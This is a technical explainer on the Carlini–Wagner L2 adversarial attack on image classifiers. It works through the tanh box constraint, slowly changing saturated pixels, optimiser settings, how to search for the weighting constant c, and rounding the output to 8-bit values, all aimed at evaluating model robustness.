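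The map x = ½(sin w + 1) has a false stationary point at w = −π/2, where x is black and the slope is zero. A pixel that starts there stays black even if brightening it would help. A small random push is enough to free it because the slope rises quickly away from that point. Tanh has no exact false stationary points, but it is much flatter near the edge of the range. At x = 0.0000005, its slope is 0.000001, compared with about 0.0007 for the sine map.

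That flat region matters because optimisers run for a limited number of steps. Levin and colleagues warn that an algorithm can stop at an approximately stationary point that is far from any exact one. With tanh, a tiny gradient in w may mean the pixel has reached its best value, or only that it is close to black or white.

### Starting from black and white pixels

The attack starts from the original image, so it needs the w that reproduces each pixel. Inverting the formula gives

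w = arctanh(2x₀ − 1), where arctanh(u) = ½ ln((1 + u)/(1 − u))

A mid-grey pixel gives w = 0, a black pixel gives arctanh(−1), which is minus infinity, and a white pixel gives plus infinity. Implementations avoid these infinities by multiplying 2x₀ − 1 by a number slightly below 1. *cw.py*, an implementation of the attack for the PyTorch machine-learning library, uses 0.999999. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), which documents a widely used library of attacks and defences, gives the same value. Carlini and Wagner get the same effect by replacing the ½ in front of tanh with a slightly larger number, so that 0 and 1 correspond to finite values of w.

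With this shrink factor, a black pixel starts at x = 0.0000005 instead of 0. The difference is far too small to see, but w starts a long way from the middle:

w = −½ ln(1.999999/0.000001) ≈ −7.25

To brighten the pixel to 0.05, the attack has to raise w by 5.78, to −½ ln 19 ≈ −1.47. This takes about 578 Adam steps if every step has its full size of 0.01. A mid-grey pixel needs only about 10 steps to go from 0.50 to 0.55, because w moves from 0 to 0.10.

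The black pixel takes about 449 of the 578 steps to brighten by 1/255, which is one level in an ordinary 8-bit image. A pixel that starts one level above black has w ≈ −2.77 and needs about 134 steps to brighten by 0.05. Saturated pixels, those at or very near 0 or 1, therefore change much more slowly than pixels only slightly further inside the box.

Moving in the other direction takes fewer steps. A mid-grey pixel comes within half a level of black after about 312 full steps, and rounding then makes it exactly black. The attack can therefore still produce black or white pixels, even though the faces are at infinity.

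By default, *cw.py* runs 1,000 steps for each value of c, so more than half of a run can pass before a saturated pixel changes much. The step size matters just as much. Comments in that code mention another PyTorch version with a step size of 0.0005. With that step size, the black pixel would need about 11,600 steps to reach 0.05, and a 1,000-step run would leave it effectively black.

A stronger shrink factor shortens the trip, at the cost of moving the starting image:

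| Shrink factor | Black pixel starts at | Starting w | Full steps to reach 0.05 | L2 shift if all 784 MNIST pixels are saturated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999999 | 0.0000005 | −7.25 | 578 | 0.000014 |
| 0.999 | 0.0005 | −3.80 | 233 | 0.014 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | −2.65 | 117 | 0.14 |

A factor of 0.999 looks like a reasonable compromise for MNIST. It removes more than half the steps, and the shift is under 1% of the mean distortion of 1.76 that Carlini and Wagner report. An evaluator who uses it should measure the final distance from the original image, not the shifted one. *cw.py* measures from the shifted image, which is harmless at 10⁻⁶ but would matter at larger shifts.

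Nicolae and colleagues undo the shrinking at the end by dividing tanh w by 0.999999, so an unchanged pixel returns exactly to its original value. The division can also take a pixel about 0.0000005 outside the box, so code that requires strictly legal values still needs a final clip.

#### When the steps are smaller than 0.01

Full-sized steps depend on the gradient being well above Adam's ε. The search over c often begins at 0.001. Suppose the margin loss has a gradient of 0.1 with respect to a black pixel. At the start the distance term has no gradient, because the pixel hasn't moved, so the gradient with respect to w is

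0.001 × 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁰

The gradient is one hundredth of ε, so Adam's step is 0.01 × 10⁻¹⁰/(10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁸), or about 0.0001, which is 1% of its full size. After 1,000 steps, w has risen by only about 0.11, and the pixel is still about 0.0000006.

This stall does less harm than it seems to, because the distance penalty would hold the pixel near black anyway. With squared L2 distance and a steady loss gradient g, the pixel settles where 2(x − x₀) = c · g. In the example, that is a change of 0.00005, about one eightieth of an 8-bit level. If c is 1 instead, the change is 0.05, the gradient in w is ten times ε, and Adam's steps are about 91% of their full size. Adam's ε therefore mostly suppresses changes that would have been smaller than about one level. The long distance w must move from −7.25 is a bigger problem, because it also slows the pixels that need to change most.

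Early stopping can make it worse. With its default settings, *cw.py* checks the objective every 100 steps and ends the run if it hasn't fallen by at least 0.01%. Suppose an image has 784 pure black and white pixels, a starting margin of 10 and a gradient of 0.1 at every pixel. Even with full-sized steps, the combined changes to all the pixels would reduce the margin by only about 0.0025% in the first 100 steps, and the run would stop. This is an extreme case, because real MNIST digits have grey edges that respond sooner, but an evaluator testing black-and-white line drawings or scanned text should turn early stopping off.

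The imbalance is much larger in implementations without Adam. The version Nicolae and colleagues document uses plain gradient descent and adjusts a single step size by repeated halving and doubling. The slope factor then applies twice. For the same gradient, a black pixel's first move is about 250 billion times smaller than a mid-grey pixel's, and no step size shared by all pixels can correct that. By this arithmetic, pure black and white pixels should barely change, and the attack would have to rely on changing grey ones. When using that version on MNIST, it is worth checking whether the saturated pixels changed at all.

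Limited precision can bring back the zero slope that clipping causes. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh w rounds to exactly −1 or 1 once w is beyond about −9 or 9, and the computed slope is then exactly zero. A pixel whose w starts at −7.25 is already close to that range, so if early steps favour an even darker value, it could get stuck at black and not respond to a later change in the gradient.

### How the three methods compare

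In the comparison that also tested the seven losses, Carlini and Wagner ran each loss with all three methods. With the margin loss every attack succeeded, and the mean L2 distances on MNIST were:

| Method | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |
| Clipping in the objective | 2.18 | 4.11 | 7.50 |
| Projection | 1.95 | 3.41 | 5.89 |

Clipping performs worst, with distances 12% to 24% longer than with tanh. Tanh and projection are within about 2% of each other, with projection slightly better in the average and worst cases.

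Projection did better more consistently with other losses. Across three cases for each of the four losses that never failed, it had a shorter mean distance than tanh in 11 of 12 comparisons. The gap was 5% to 6% for cross-entropy and usually smaller for the others.

Tanh did worst of the three methods with the losses that often failed. For f₂, the difference of probabilities, the average-case success rate was 44% with tanh, 63% with clipping and 74% with projection. In the worst case, the rates were 18%, 40% and 53%. Tanh also had the lowest success rate in every case for the other two failing losses, f₃ and f₄. This is probably because these losses already have tiny gradients near the original image, and tanh multiplies them by another tiny number at black and white pixels.

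Carlini and Wagner still use tanh in their final L2 attack. They say only that the choice of method matters less for the best losses, which is true of tanh and projection but understates how much clipping hurts the results. The 200,000 iterations per instance also gave saturated pixels plenty of time to move, so tanh could compare less well in shorter runs.

Chen, Sharma and colleagues provide a useful check with 1,000 iterations for each value of c. Their attack adds a penalty to the Carlini–Wagner objective, and when the weight of that penalty is zero, the two objectives are identical. They solved it once with tanh and Adam and once with projection and their own form of momentum. The mean L2 distances on MNIST were:

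| Method | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh with Adam | 1.377 | 1.972 | 2.639 |
| Projection with momentum | 1.369 | 1.953 | 2.510 |

Success rates were at least 99.8% throughout. Projection was again slightly better, by about 1% or less in the first two cases and 5% in the worst. Saturated pixels that change slowly would produce this pattern, since the hardest targets require the largest changes. But the optimisers also differ, so tanh may not be responsible for the gap.

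The reason to use tanh is therefore convenience. It guarantees a valid image at every step and works unmodified with any optimiser that doesn't support bounds, including ones with momentum. It also avoids the wide flat regions that made clipping unreliable. The evidence here doesn't show that tanh finds closer adversarial examples than projection does, and an evaluator who replaces it with careful projection shouldn't expect a weaker attack.

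### Estimated gradients and sparse changes

Black-box attacks show the effect of saturated pixels more directly. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) adapted the Carlini–Wagner attack to models whose class probabilities are available but whose weights are hidden. It estimates a gradient by changing one variable by 0.0001 in each direction and comparing the two results.

On MNIST, the researchers found that tanh could make these estimates vanish when pixels were close to 0 or 1, because of limited numerical accuracy. In the worked example, where w = −7.25, moving w by 0.0001 changes the pixel by about 10⁻¹⁰. Near −1, 32-bit arithmetic can only store values of tanh w about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so both trial images will usually contain the same pixel value, making the estimated gradient zero. A white-box attack computes the gradient from a formula, which gives a small but usable number that Adam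 can scale up.

The ZOO paper therefore used projection on MNIST and kept tanh on CIFAR-10, where most pixels are away from the limits and tanh converged faster. This faster convergence is the only result favouring tanh over projection, and the paper gives no figures for it. On MNIST, ZOO with projection and a form of Adam reached 98.9% of its targets with a mean L2 distance of 1.99, while the white-box attack with tanh reached all of them with a mean of 2.01, so projection evidently didn't disrupt Adam's momentum enough to matter.

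A different problem arises when the attacker wants to change few pixels. The elastic-net attack of Chen, Sharma and colleagues minimises

c · f(x) + β · ‖x − x₀‖₁ + ‖x − x₀‖₂²

where x and x₀ are now whole images, f is the margin loss and the L1 distance ‖x − x₀‖₁ is the sum of the absolute pixel changes. Increasing β should favour images in which many pixels don't change at all. They first tried tanh with Adam and found that β had very little effect. They then replaced it with iterative shrinkage-thresholding. In each iteration, this method takes a gradient step on the other two terms and then treats each pixel as follows:

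- If the pixel is within β of its original value, return it to that value.
- Otherwise, move it towards its original value by β and clip it to the box.

With β = 0.01 and an original value of 0.50, a proposed value of 0.507 goes back to 0.50 and a proposed value of 0.53 becomes 0.52. These were the mean L1 distances on MNIST:

| Method | β | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
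| Tanh | 0 | 13.93 | 22.46 | 32.30 |
| Tanh | 0.01 | 12.98 | 22.27 | 31.41 |
| Shrinkage-thresholding | 0 | 14.04 | 22.63 | 31.43 |
| Shrinkage-thresholding | 0.01 | 7.27 | 13.56 | 20.77 |

In the average case, the L1 distance fell by 40% with shrinkage-thresholding and by less than 1% with tanh. The changes made with shrinkage-thresholding were sparser but individually larger, and the mean L2 distance rose from 1.95 to 2.40. The researchers attribute tanh's failure to the kink in the L1 distance at zero change, where the slope jumps from −1 to 1. Ordinary gradient steps handle such kinks poorly and rarely land on them. Other optimisers, including plain gradient descent, were just as insensitive with tanh.

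The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the two methods apply different penalties at the same β. Standard shrinkage-thresholding moves each pixel by the step size times β, but the published formula uses β alone. When the algorithm settles on a changed pixel, the gradient step must cancel the shrinkage, so the step size times the gradient equals β. With the step size and β both at 0.01, the gradient is 1, as it would be under an L1 penalty with a weight of 1. The tanh version used a weight of 0.01, which should reduce each pixel's change by only about 0.005 for a fixed c and loss gradient. Its small response is therefore much closer to what minimizing the objective would produce than the table suggests. A fairer test would raise β to about 1 for tanh, but the published values stop at 0.01.

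Shrinkage-thresholding has an advantage for sparse changes because it can return a pixel exactly to its original value. But its simple formula for each pixel no longer applies once the L1 penalty contains a tanh. The ordinary L2 attack doesn't have this limitation because its distance term is smooth.

The same change of variables can enforce other limits. Nicolae and colleagues use it for an L∞ attack by mapping each w to the range that both the distortion limit and the box allow. If the limit is 0.1, a pixel at 0.95 can then vary only between 0.85 and 1. Softmax similarly keeps probability vectors valid, and the tanh formula for a pixel is the first entry of the softmax of w and −w. As with tanh, a probability of exactly 0 would need an infinite input. Writing each probability as the square of a variable, with the squares required to sum to 1, makes 0 reachable but adds false stationary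 points where a probability is 0. Levin and colleagues prove that none of these points passes a second-order test, which also checks the curvature, so an optimiser that uses curvature can escape them.

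## Setting the constant that weighs distortion against success

The margin loss handles the label and the tanh change of variables handles the box, which leaves the constant c. The L2 attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′)

where x′ is the altered image and f is the margin loss. If c is too small, the distance term holds the image short of the decision boundary and the attack fails. If c is too large, the loss term swamps the distance term, and the attack tends to return a longer change than it needs.

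A value of c from another paper may not mean the same thing. Szegedy and colleagues multiply the distance by their constant, so it corresponds to 1/c here. Papers also differ on whether to square the distance, even when they describe the same attack. Carlini and Wagner write the L-BFGS objective with a squared distance, while *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) uses an unsquared one.

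### A linear example

Suppose the logits are linear in the pixels, there is a single rival class, and no pixel reaches 0 or 1. At the original image, the rival's logit is m higher than the target's. Let g be the gradient of the target's logit minus the rival's, and ‖g‖ its length. With κ = 0, a change δ gives a loss of

f = max(m − g·δ, 0)

A change of a given length closes the gap fastest when it points along g. If its length is s, the remaining gap is m − s‖g‖, so the smallest successful change has length

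d* = m/‖g‖

Until the gap closes, the objective in this direction is s² + c(m − s‖g‖). Its slope is 2s − c‖g‖, which is zero at s = c‖g‖/2. If this point comes before d*, the minimiser stops there and the attack fails. The minimiser reaches the boundary only if c‖g‖/2 is at least m/‖g‖, so the threshold for c is

c* = 2m/‖g‖² = 2d*/‖g‖

With m = 4 and ‖g‖ = 2, the smallest successful change has length 2, and c* is also 2. At c = 1, the minimiser has length 1, half of what is needed, and leaves a gap of 2. At c = 10, the slope formula would give a minimiser at s = 10, but the loss is zero from s = 2 onwards and only the distance term keeps rising. The minimiser is therefore at s = 2, as it is for c = 2.

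The constant c must be larger when an image needs a larger change, and smaller when the network's logits are steeper. Multiplying all the logits by 100 raises m to 400 and ‖g‖ to 200, which leaves the distance d* at 2 but lowers c* to 0.02. This is why distilled networks, which have very large logits, need a smaller c.

The constant c* also depends on the confidence κ. If the target has to lead by 4, the attack must close a gap of 8 instead of 4, which doubles both the distance and c* from 2 to 4.

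### Squared and unsquared distance

Carlini and Wagner introduce the penalty with an unsquared norm, ‖δ‖, but square it in their L2 attack without explaining why. A user of their code asked about this on GitHub in January 2024, under the heading "L2 regularization term is squared. Why here specifically? Which impact?" The linear example mostly answers the question.

Without the square, the objective is s + c(m − s‖g‖) until the gap closes. Its slope, 1 − c‖g‖, is the same at every point along the way. If c is below 1/‖g‖, the best choice is to leave the image unchanged. If c is above 1/‖g‖, the best choice is to go all the way to the boundary. With ‖g‖ = 2, the threshold is 0.5:

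| c | Length of change, squared | Gap left, squared | Length of change, unsquared | Gap left, unsquared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 3.5 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Once c is large enough, the squared and unsquared forms have the same minimiser, because the image with the smallest distance also has the smallest squared distance. The unsquared form either leaves the image unchanged or moves it all the way to the boundary, and the value of c at which it switches doesn't depend on how far away the boundary is. The squared form moves the image further as c rises, so a failed run still makes some progress towards the boundary.

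The squared form is also easier to optimise when starting from the original image. The gradient of ‖δ‖ is δ/‖δ‖, which is 0/0 when δ is zero, and software that computes gradients automatically can return an undefined value there. The gradient of ‖δ‖² is 2δ, which is zero at the start, so any positive c lets the first step change the image as long as the loss has a nonzero gradient.

The earlier explanation of why probability losses do badly relied on the rule that c must exceed 1/|∇f(x)| before the image can move, but that rule applies to the unsquared distance. With a squared distance, a loss slope of 2⁻²⁰ and c = 1, the image moves by about 0.0000005. The attack still needs an enormous c to move the image far enough to succeed.

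### A large c does no harm to an exact minimiser

Suppose x̂ is an exact global minimiser of the objective for some c, and it succeeds, so f(x̂) = 0. Let x″ be any other successful image. Then

‖x̂ − x‖² = ‖x̂ − x‖² + c·f(x̂) ≤ ‖x″ − x‖² + c·f(x″) = ‖x″ − x‖²

No successful image is closer than x̂, whatever the value of c. *Exact Penalty Principle* (Ye, 2011) uses the same argument for a more general class of problems.

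The proof depends on the cut-off, which gives every successful image the same loss. Cross-entropy has no cut-off, so its minimiser moves farther from the original image as c grows. In the linear example, the exact minimiser under cross-entropy has length 2 at c = 4, about 2.54 at c = 10 and about 3.64 at c = 100. Under the margin loss, it has length 2 at all three values of c.

If an attack could minimise the objective exactly, even a failed run would give a lower bound on d*, the distance to the nearest adversarial example. That example has zero loss, so its objective value is d*², and the minimum of the objective can't be higher. At c = 1 in the linear example, the minimum is 1² + 1 × 2 = 3, so d* is at least √3, or about 1.73. Failed runs of a real attack give no such bound, because gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the global minimum.

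In *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020) analyse gradient steps with projection on ReLU networks, whose units replace negative values with zero. They prove that a successful attack converges to a stationary point on the class boundary if its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. That point needn't be the nearest one on the boundary, and the proof doesn't cover Adam with a fixed step size, which the standard attack uses.

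### Why a large c still lengthens the change

The harm from a large c therefore comes from the optimiser. Carlini and Wagner explain it as they did for the probability losses, by saying that the loss determines the first steps and the distance has no influence on them. Adam's update rule suggests two ways this could enlarge the perturbation.

First, when the loss term dominates, Adam takes a nearly full-sized step on every pixel, including those that hardly affect the logits. In the linear example, the shortest successful change instead moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient. If the pixel gradients follow a bell curve around zero, moving all pixels equally reaches the boundary with a change about 25% longer than necessary. The distance term should correct this by pulling the pixels that contribute little back toward their original values, but with a large c it has little effect until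 the image is classified as the target.

The second is that Adam's updates depend on past gradients. Suppose the loss has a gradient of 0.1 at some pixel and c is 1,000, so the loss term contributes 100. Once the target class has the highest score, this contribution drops to zero. With Adam's usual settings, momentum still carries the pixel outwards by about nine more full steps. If the pixel has then changed by 0.05, the distance term pulls it back with a gradient of only 0.1. Adam divides that by a running measure of gradient size that is still close to 100, so at first the pixel moves back by about a thousandth of a full step per iteration. That measure takes roughly 1,400 steps to halve.

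With c = 2, the loss term contributes 0.2, about as much as the distance gradient, and the pixel comes back at half speed or faster.

### Whether a suitable c always exists

Carlini and Wagner say that the constrained and penalised problems are equivalent, meaning that some c > 0 gives both the same optimal solution, but they do not prove it. In optimisation theory, a penalty is exact when a finite constant makes the solutions match, and not every penalty is exact.

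Jiao, Pham and Nguyen (2025), in *Exact penalty functions in optimization with unbounded constraint sets*, give a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. For this attack, it says that some finite c must satisfy

c · f(x′) ≥ d*² − ‖x′ − x‖²

for every image x′ in the box. The right-hand side is the squared distance that an image saves by stopping short of the nearest adversarial example, and the penalty has to cancel that saving. The threshold c* is the smallest constant that does so for every image. Any c above it gives exactly the same minimisers as the constrained problem.

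In the linear example, an image at distance s along g saves d*² − s² in distortion and has a loss of ‖g‖(d* − s). The ratio of the saving to the loss is (d* + s)/‖g‖, which rises towards the earlier c* = 2d*/‖g‖ as the image approaches the boundary.

The condition fails if, near the boundary, the loss shrinks much faster than the distortion saved by stopping short. Squaring the margin loss to remove its kink can cause this. In the linear example, the objective becomes s² + c(4 − 2s)², which is minimised at s = 8c/(1 + 4c). The minimiser is 1.6 at c = 1, about 1.95 at c = 10 and 1.9995 at c = 1,000. It never reaches 2, so no finite c is enough. An attack with this loss would succeed only if the optimiser happened to overshoot.

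Jiao and colleagues give another example, minimising x³ subject to x² = 0 with x² as the penalty. No c works, but only because x³ falls without limit as x becomes more negative. If x had to stay between −1 and 1, any c above 1 would work. Pixel values are bounded, so an image attack can't fail in this way.

The claim does hold for the margin loss on the networks that Carlini and Wagner trained, provided that some image in the box gives the target label. The convolutions, ReLU units, max pooling and fully connected layers in these networks are all piecewise linear. As Rottmann and colleagues note, the logits of such a network are linear on each of a finite number of regions. The margin loss therefore has finitely many slopes and can't flatten out gradually as it approaches zero. So for some k > 0, f(x′) is at least k times the distance from x′ to the nearest image with zero loss. If that distance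 is e, stopping at x′ can reduce the squared distance from the original image by at most 2d*·e, so c = 2d*/k is large enough. Ye calls this kind of lower limit an error bound and proves more general results from it.

Zero loss doesn't quite guarantee success, because the loss is also zero when the target's logit ties with the highest other logit. The exact minimiser lies on this boundary, where the classifier might output either class. In practice the optimiser usually steps back and forth across the boundary, and the attack keeps an image classified as the target. The code for the L0 version of the attack (Carlini, 2016, *l0_attack.py*) avoids ties by requiring the target's logit to lead by 0.01.

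Networks with smooth activation functions need a further condition. A second theorem by Jiao and colleagues, applied to this attack, guarantees a finite c if the gradient of the logit gap is nonzero at all of the nearest adversarial examples. If some pixels there are at 0 or 1, there must also be a direction that reduces the gap while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The gradient is unlikely to be exactly zero there, but a very small gradient is more plausible and can make c* very large, though still finite.

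#### When c is large enough but gradient descent still fails

These theorems apply to global minimisers. Ye points out that a local minimum of the penalised problem solves the original one only under extra conditions. Without them, gradient descent can stop at an image that isn't classified as the target, even though c is above c*.

The loss f₂, the difference between two probabilities, shows how large the effect can be. With two classes, a starting gap of m = 14 and ‖g‖ = 2, d* is 7. The objective is about c at the original image, where f₂ is almost exactly 1, and 7² = 49 at the boundary, where f₂ is zero. Any c above about 49 therefore makes the boundary the global minimum.

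Gradient descent starts where the slope of f₂ is only about 0.000003, so with c = 100 it settles in a local minimum less than 0.0002 from the original image. Removing this minimum requires a c of about 110,000, more than 2,000 times c* for f₂. With the margin loss, c* is 7, and gradient descent doesn't need a larger c.

### What the experiments show about c

Carlini and Wagner ran the attack on MNIST with the margin loss and fixed values of c from 0.01 to 100. It rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but the mean distance grew as c increased.

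For small c, the mean distance is hard to interpret because it covers only the images on which the attack succeeded. Above c = 1, the attack succeeds on every image, so a change in the sample can't explain why the mean keeps growing. Exact minimisers would stay at the same distance as c increases, so the growth is good evidence that the optimiser isn't finding them.

They recommend the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. For 70% of images, this gave a distance within 5% of the smallest that the same attack found with any c, and for 98% it was within 30%. That is good support for a rule of thumb, though trying other values of c can still find a closer example. The comparison covers only the choice of c, so even the smallest distance found may be larger than the true minimum.

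The range from 0.1 to 1 applies to one network and isn't a standard setting. Rony and colleagues ran the attack with nine search steps on MNIST and found that the best c for each image varied from about 0.0005 to 32 (2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵). Networks trained with adversarial examples often needed a higher c. This follows from the linear formula if such training moves the boundary further away or makes the logits less steep. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) also reports that the best weight varies by orders of magnitude between images and between models.

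### Searching for c

Because c* varies so much, the attack has to search for it separately for each image. In the reference code, Carlini (2016), in *l2_attack.py*, the search works as follows:

1. Start with c = 0.001 and run the full optimisation.
2. If the attack fails and has never succeeded, multiply c by 10.
3. After the first success, try the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that succeeded.
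4. Stop after nine values of c, and return the closest adversarial example from any of them.

For the linear example, where c* = 2, an exact minimiser would produce this search:

| Step | c | Length of change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | fails |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | fails |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | fails |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | fails |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | succeeds |
| 6 | 5.5 | 2 | succeeds |
| 7 | 3.25 | 2 | succeeds |
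| 8 | 2.125 | 2 | succeeds |
| 9 | 1.5625 | 1.5625 | fails |

Nine steps of the search narrow the threshold to between 1.5625 and 2.125. According to a comment in the code, c is halved after a success, but the code takes the midpoint, which equals half of c only when no value has failed yet.

The search assumes that if one value of c succeeds, every larger value will too. This is true of exact minimisers. Let x₁ and x₂ be minimisers for c₁ and a larger c₂, with squared distances D₁ and D₂ and losses f₁ and f₂ (here, values of the margin loss at the two images). Each image is at least as good as the other for its own constant:

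D₁ + c₁f₁ ≤ D₂ + c₁f₂

D₂ + c₂f₂ ≤ D₁ + c₂f₁

Adding these gives (c₂ − c₁)(f₂ − f₁) ≤ 0, so f₂ can't be larger than f₁. Gradient descent doesn't guarantee this. It might succeed at one c and fail at a larger one, and the search could then settle on the wrong range. But the code keeps the closest adversarial example from all nine steps, so a later failure doesn't lose it. This also helps when the smallest working c isn't the best.

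The code counts a run as successful if the image reached the target at any iteration, even if the last iteration failed. A run with c slightly below c* can therefore succeed by overshooting the minimum. In the linear example with c = 1.9, the minimum is at a length of 1.9, and an overshoot of just over 0.1 would count as a success. The smallest successful c is therefore only a rough estimate of the threshold.

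#### Where the search can run out

Nine steps can raise c from 0.001 to 100,000 at most. This is plenty for most models with pixels between 0 and 1, but the threshold c* depends on the pixel scale. If the linear example used pixel values from 0 to 255 and measured distance in those units, ‖g‖ would be 255 times smaller and c* would be 255² times larger, about 130,000. All nine steps would then fail, even though only the units have changed.

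The Perceptron Robustness Benchmark, which includes a version of the attack based on Carlini's code, avoids this by dividing the squared distance by the square of the pixel range. Its default search has five steps and starts at c = 0.01, so on the linear example it would end at c = 5.5. The library that Nicolae and colleagues document stops searching when c exceeds an upper limit. If an attack fails, the evaluator should check the largest c it tried before concluding anything about the model.

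The midpoint rule is also a little inefficient for a constant that varies over orders of magnitude. After the success at c = 10, four midpoint steps leave a range whose upper end is 36% above its lower end. Using the square root of the product of the two ends instead would reduce that gap to about 15% in four steps.

When the search for c has ten or more steps, the code uses the last one to rerun the attack with the smallest c that has succeeded. It resets Adam and starts from the same image, so the rerun should give the same result apart from small numerical differences. If no c has succeeded, the last step tries c = 10¹⁰.

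The L0 code uses a simpler rule. It starts c at 0.001, doubles it after each failure, and stops at the first success or once c reaches 2 million. On the linear example, this would succeed on the twelfth try, at c = 2.048. Doubling overshoots the threshold by at most a factor of two, but it can take many more runs when the threshold is high.

The same search works when the objective uses a measure other than distance. *Adversarial Examples can be Effective Data Augmentation for Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2021) uses it with mutual information, which measures how much two inputs reveal about each other.

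### The cost of the search and the risk of fixing c

Carlini's code allows 10,000 iterations for each of the nine values of c. Each iteration takes one forward pass through the model to compute the logits and one backward pass to compute the gradient, so a full attack on one image and one target takes 90,000 of each. Attacking all nine wrong classes of an MNIST digit takes 810,000 of each.

Most of those iterations bring little benefit. Carlini and Wagner report that Adam converged to 95% of the optimum within 1,000 iterations 92% of the time. Cutting each run to 1,000 iterations reduces the total to 9,000, but the attack is still slow. Rony and colleagues needed more than 35 hours to attack 1,000 ImageNet photographs without a chosen target, or about two minutes per image. This slowness has encouraged researchers to develop attacks that don't use c.

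The simplest way to reduce computation is to fix c and run the optimisation once. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) suggests this to speed up the attack. Compared with a nine-step search for c, it cuts the work by a factor of nine.

However, fixing c can make a comparison between models meaningless. Suppose model A has m = 4 and ‖g‖ = 2, as before, and model B has logits half as large, so that m = 2 and ‖g‖ = 1. Both models make the same decisions, and both have an adversarial example at distance 2, but c* is 2 for model A and 4 for model B. With c fixed at 3, the attack succeeds on A and fails on B, so B looks more robust only because its logits are smaller. A fixed c can also make an adversarially trained model look more robust than it is, since these models often need a higher c.

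If compute allows only one run per image, a c that is too large is safer than one that is too small. The distances will probably be too long, but each success still gives a valid upper bound on d*, while a failure gives none. It is better to search for c on a small sample of images for each model, then fix it near the upper end of the values that worked. The evaluator can then run the full search on any image where the fixed value fails.

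## Running the attack and checking the result

A complete run of the L2 attack combines the margin loss, the tanh change of variables and the search for c. For one image x and one target class t, the steps are:

1. Scale the image so that its pixels lie between 0 and 1, and make sure that the model returns logits.
2. Compute the starting w from the image, with a shrink factor that keeps black and white pixels finite. Set c to 0.001 and the best distance to infinity.
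3. Reset w to its starting value and clear Adam's running averages.
4. Compute the image x′ = ½(tanh w + 1), its logits and the objective ‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′).
5. If the classifier assigns x′ to t with a lead of at least κ, and x′ is closer to x than any earlier success, save x′ and its distance.
6. Let Adam update w, then return to step 4 until the run has used all its iterations or the objective has stopped falling.
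7. Raise c if the run never succeeded, or lower it if it did, and return to step 3 until the search has used all its values of c.
8. If there is time, repeat the process from other starting points near the image.
9. Round the best image to 256 levels per pixel, repair it if it no longer works, and return it with its final distance. If no run succeeded, report a failure.

Step 5 has to happen in every iteration, because the last image of a run may well fail even if earlier ones succeeded.

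### Choosing the settings

Carlini and Wagner tried plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam. All three found equally good adversarial examples, but Adam found them much sooner. With 1,000 iterations, about one run in twelve still stops noticeably short of the optimum, which is acceptable while someone is developing a test. Doubling the number of iterations on a sample of images is a good check before reporting results. If the median distance falls by more than a percent or two, the runs were too short.

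The best step size depends on the size of the image, because Adam's first step changes every w by about the same amount. With a step size of 0.01, a mid-grey pixel moves by about 0.005. A colour image of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 pixel values, and moving all of them by 0.005 gives an L2 distance of 2.6. Carlini and Wagner's mean final distance for random ImageNet targets is 0.96, so the first step can be more than twice that distance, and the distance term must then reduce the distortion. On CIFAR-10 the same step has a length of 0.28, against a final mean of 0.33. A step size of 0.001 seems more sensible for large photographs, if the run has enough iterations.

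In *nn robust attacks*, the notes that accompany the original code, Carlini (2016) says that changing each setting one way makes the attack stronger and changing it the other way makes it faster. This is true of the number of iterations, but a smaller step size can make the attack weaker in a short run.

Early stopping saves time once the objective is flat, but it can also end a run that has only started slowly, as happens with saturated pixels. The torchattacks code sums the objective over a whole batch of images and stops all of them if the total has risen since the last check, so the result for one image can depend on which other images were in its batch.

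Random starts are meant to help gradient descent escape poor local minima. Carlini and Wagner pick starting points uniformly from a ball around the original image, with a radius equal to the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. In high dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume is near its surface, so these points are nearly as far from the original image as that example, but in random directions. Moving in a random direction barely affects the logits. In the linear example from the search for c, with 784 pixels, a random change typically moves the gap by about 1/28 as much as a change of the same length along the gradient. A random start is therefore seldom adversarial itself, but it gives gradient descent a new path to the decision boundary.

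Each extra random start takes as much computation as a full run. The paper doesn't say whether every start needs its own search for c. Reusing the value of c that worked best when starting from the original image takes less computation than searching again. Neither Carlini's L2 code nor torchattacks has a setting for random starts, so an evaluator who wants them has to add them.

### Rounding to 256 levels

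The optimiser treats pixel values as continuous, but an ordinary image file stores them as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The attack's output must therefore be rounded before it is saved, and a minimally distorted example may no longer be classified as the target after rounding.

Suppose four pixels affect the gap between the target and its only rival, and the target starts 1.3 behind. The table lists changes in levels, and its second column shows how much one level closes the gap.

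| Pixel | Gain per level | Attack's change | After rounding | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1 | 2 |

The attack's change gains 1.32, which puts the target ahead by 0.02. Rounding reduces the gain to 1.0 and leaves the target 0.3 behind. Carlini and Wagner repair such images with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time. Here, raising the fourth pixel by one more level increases the gain to 1.7 and puts the target ahead by 0.4.

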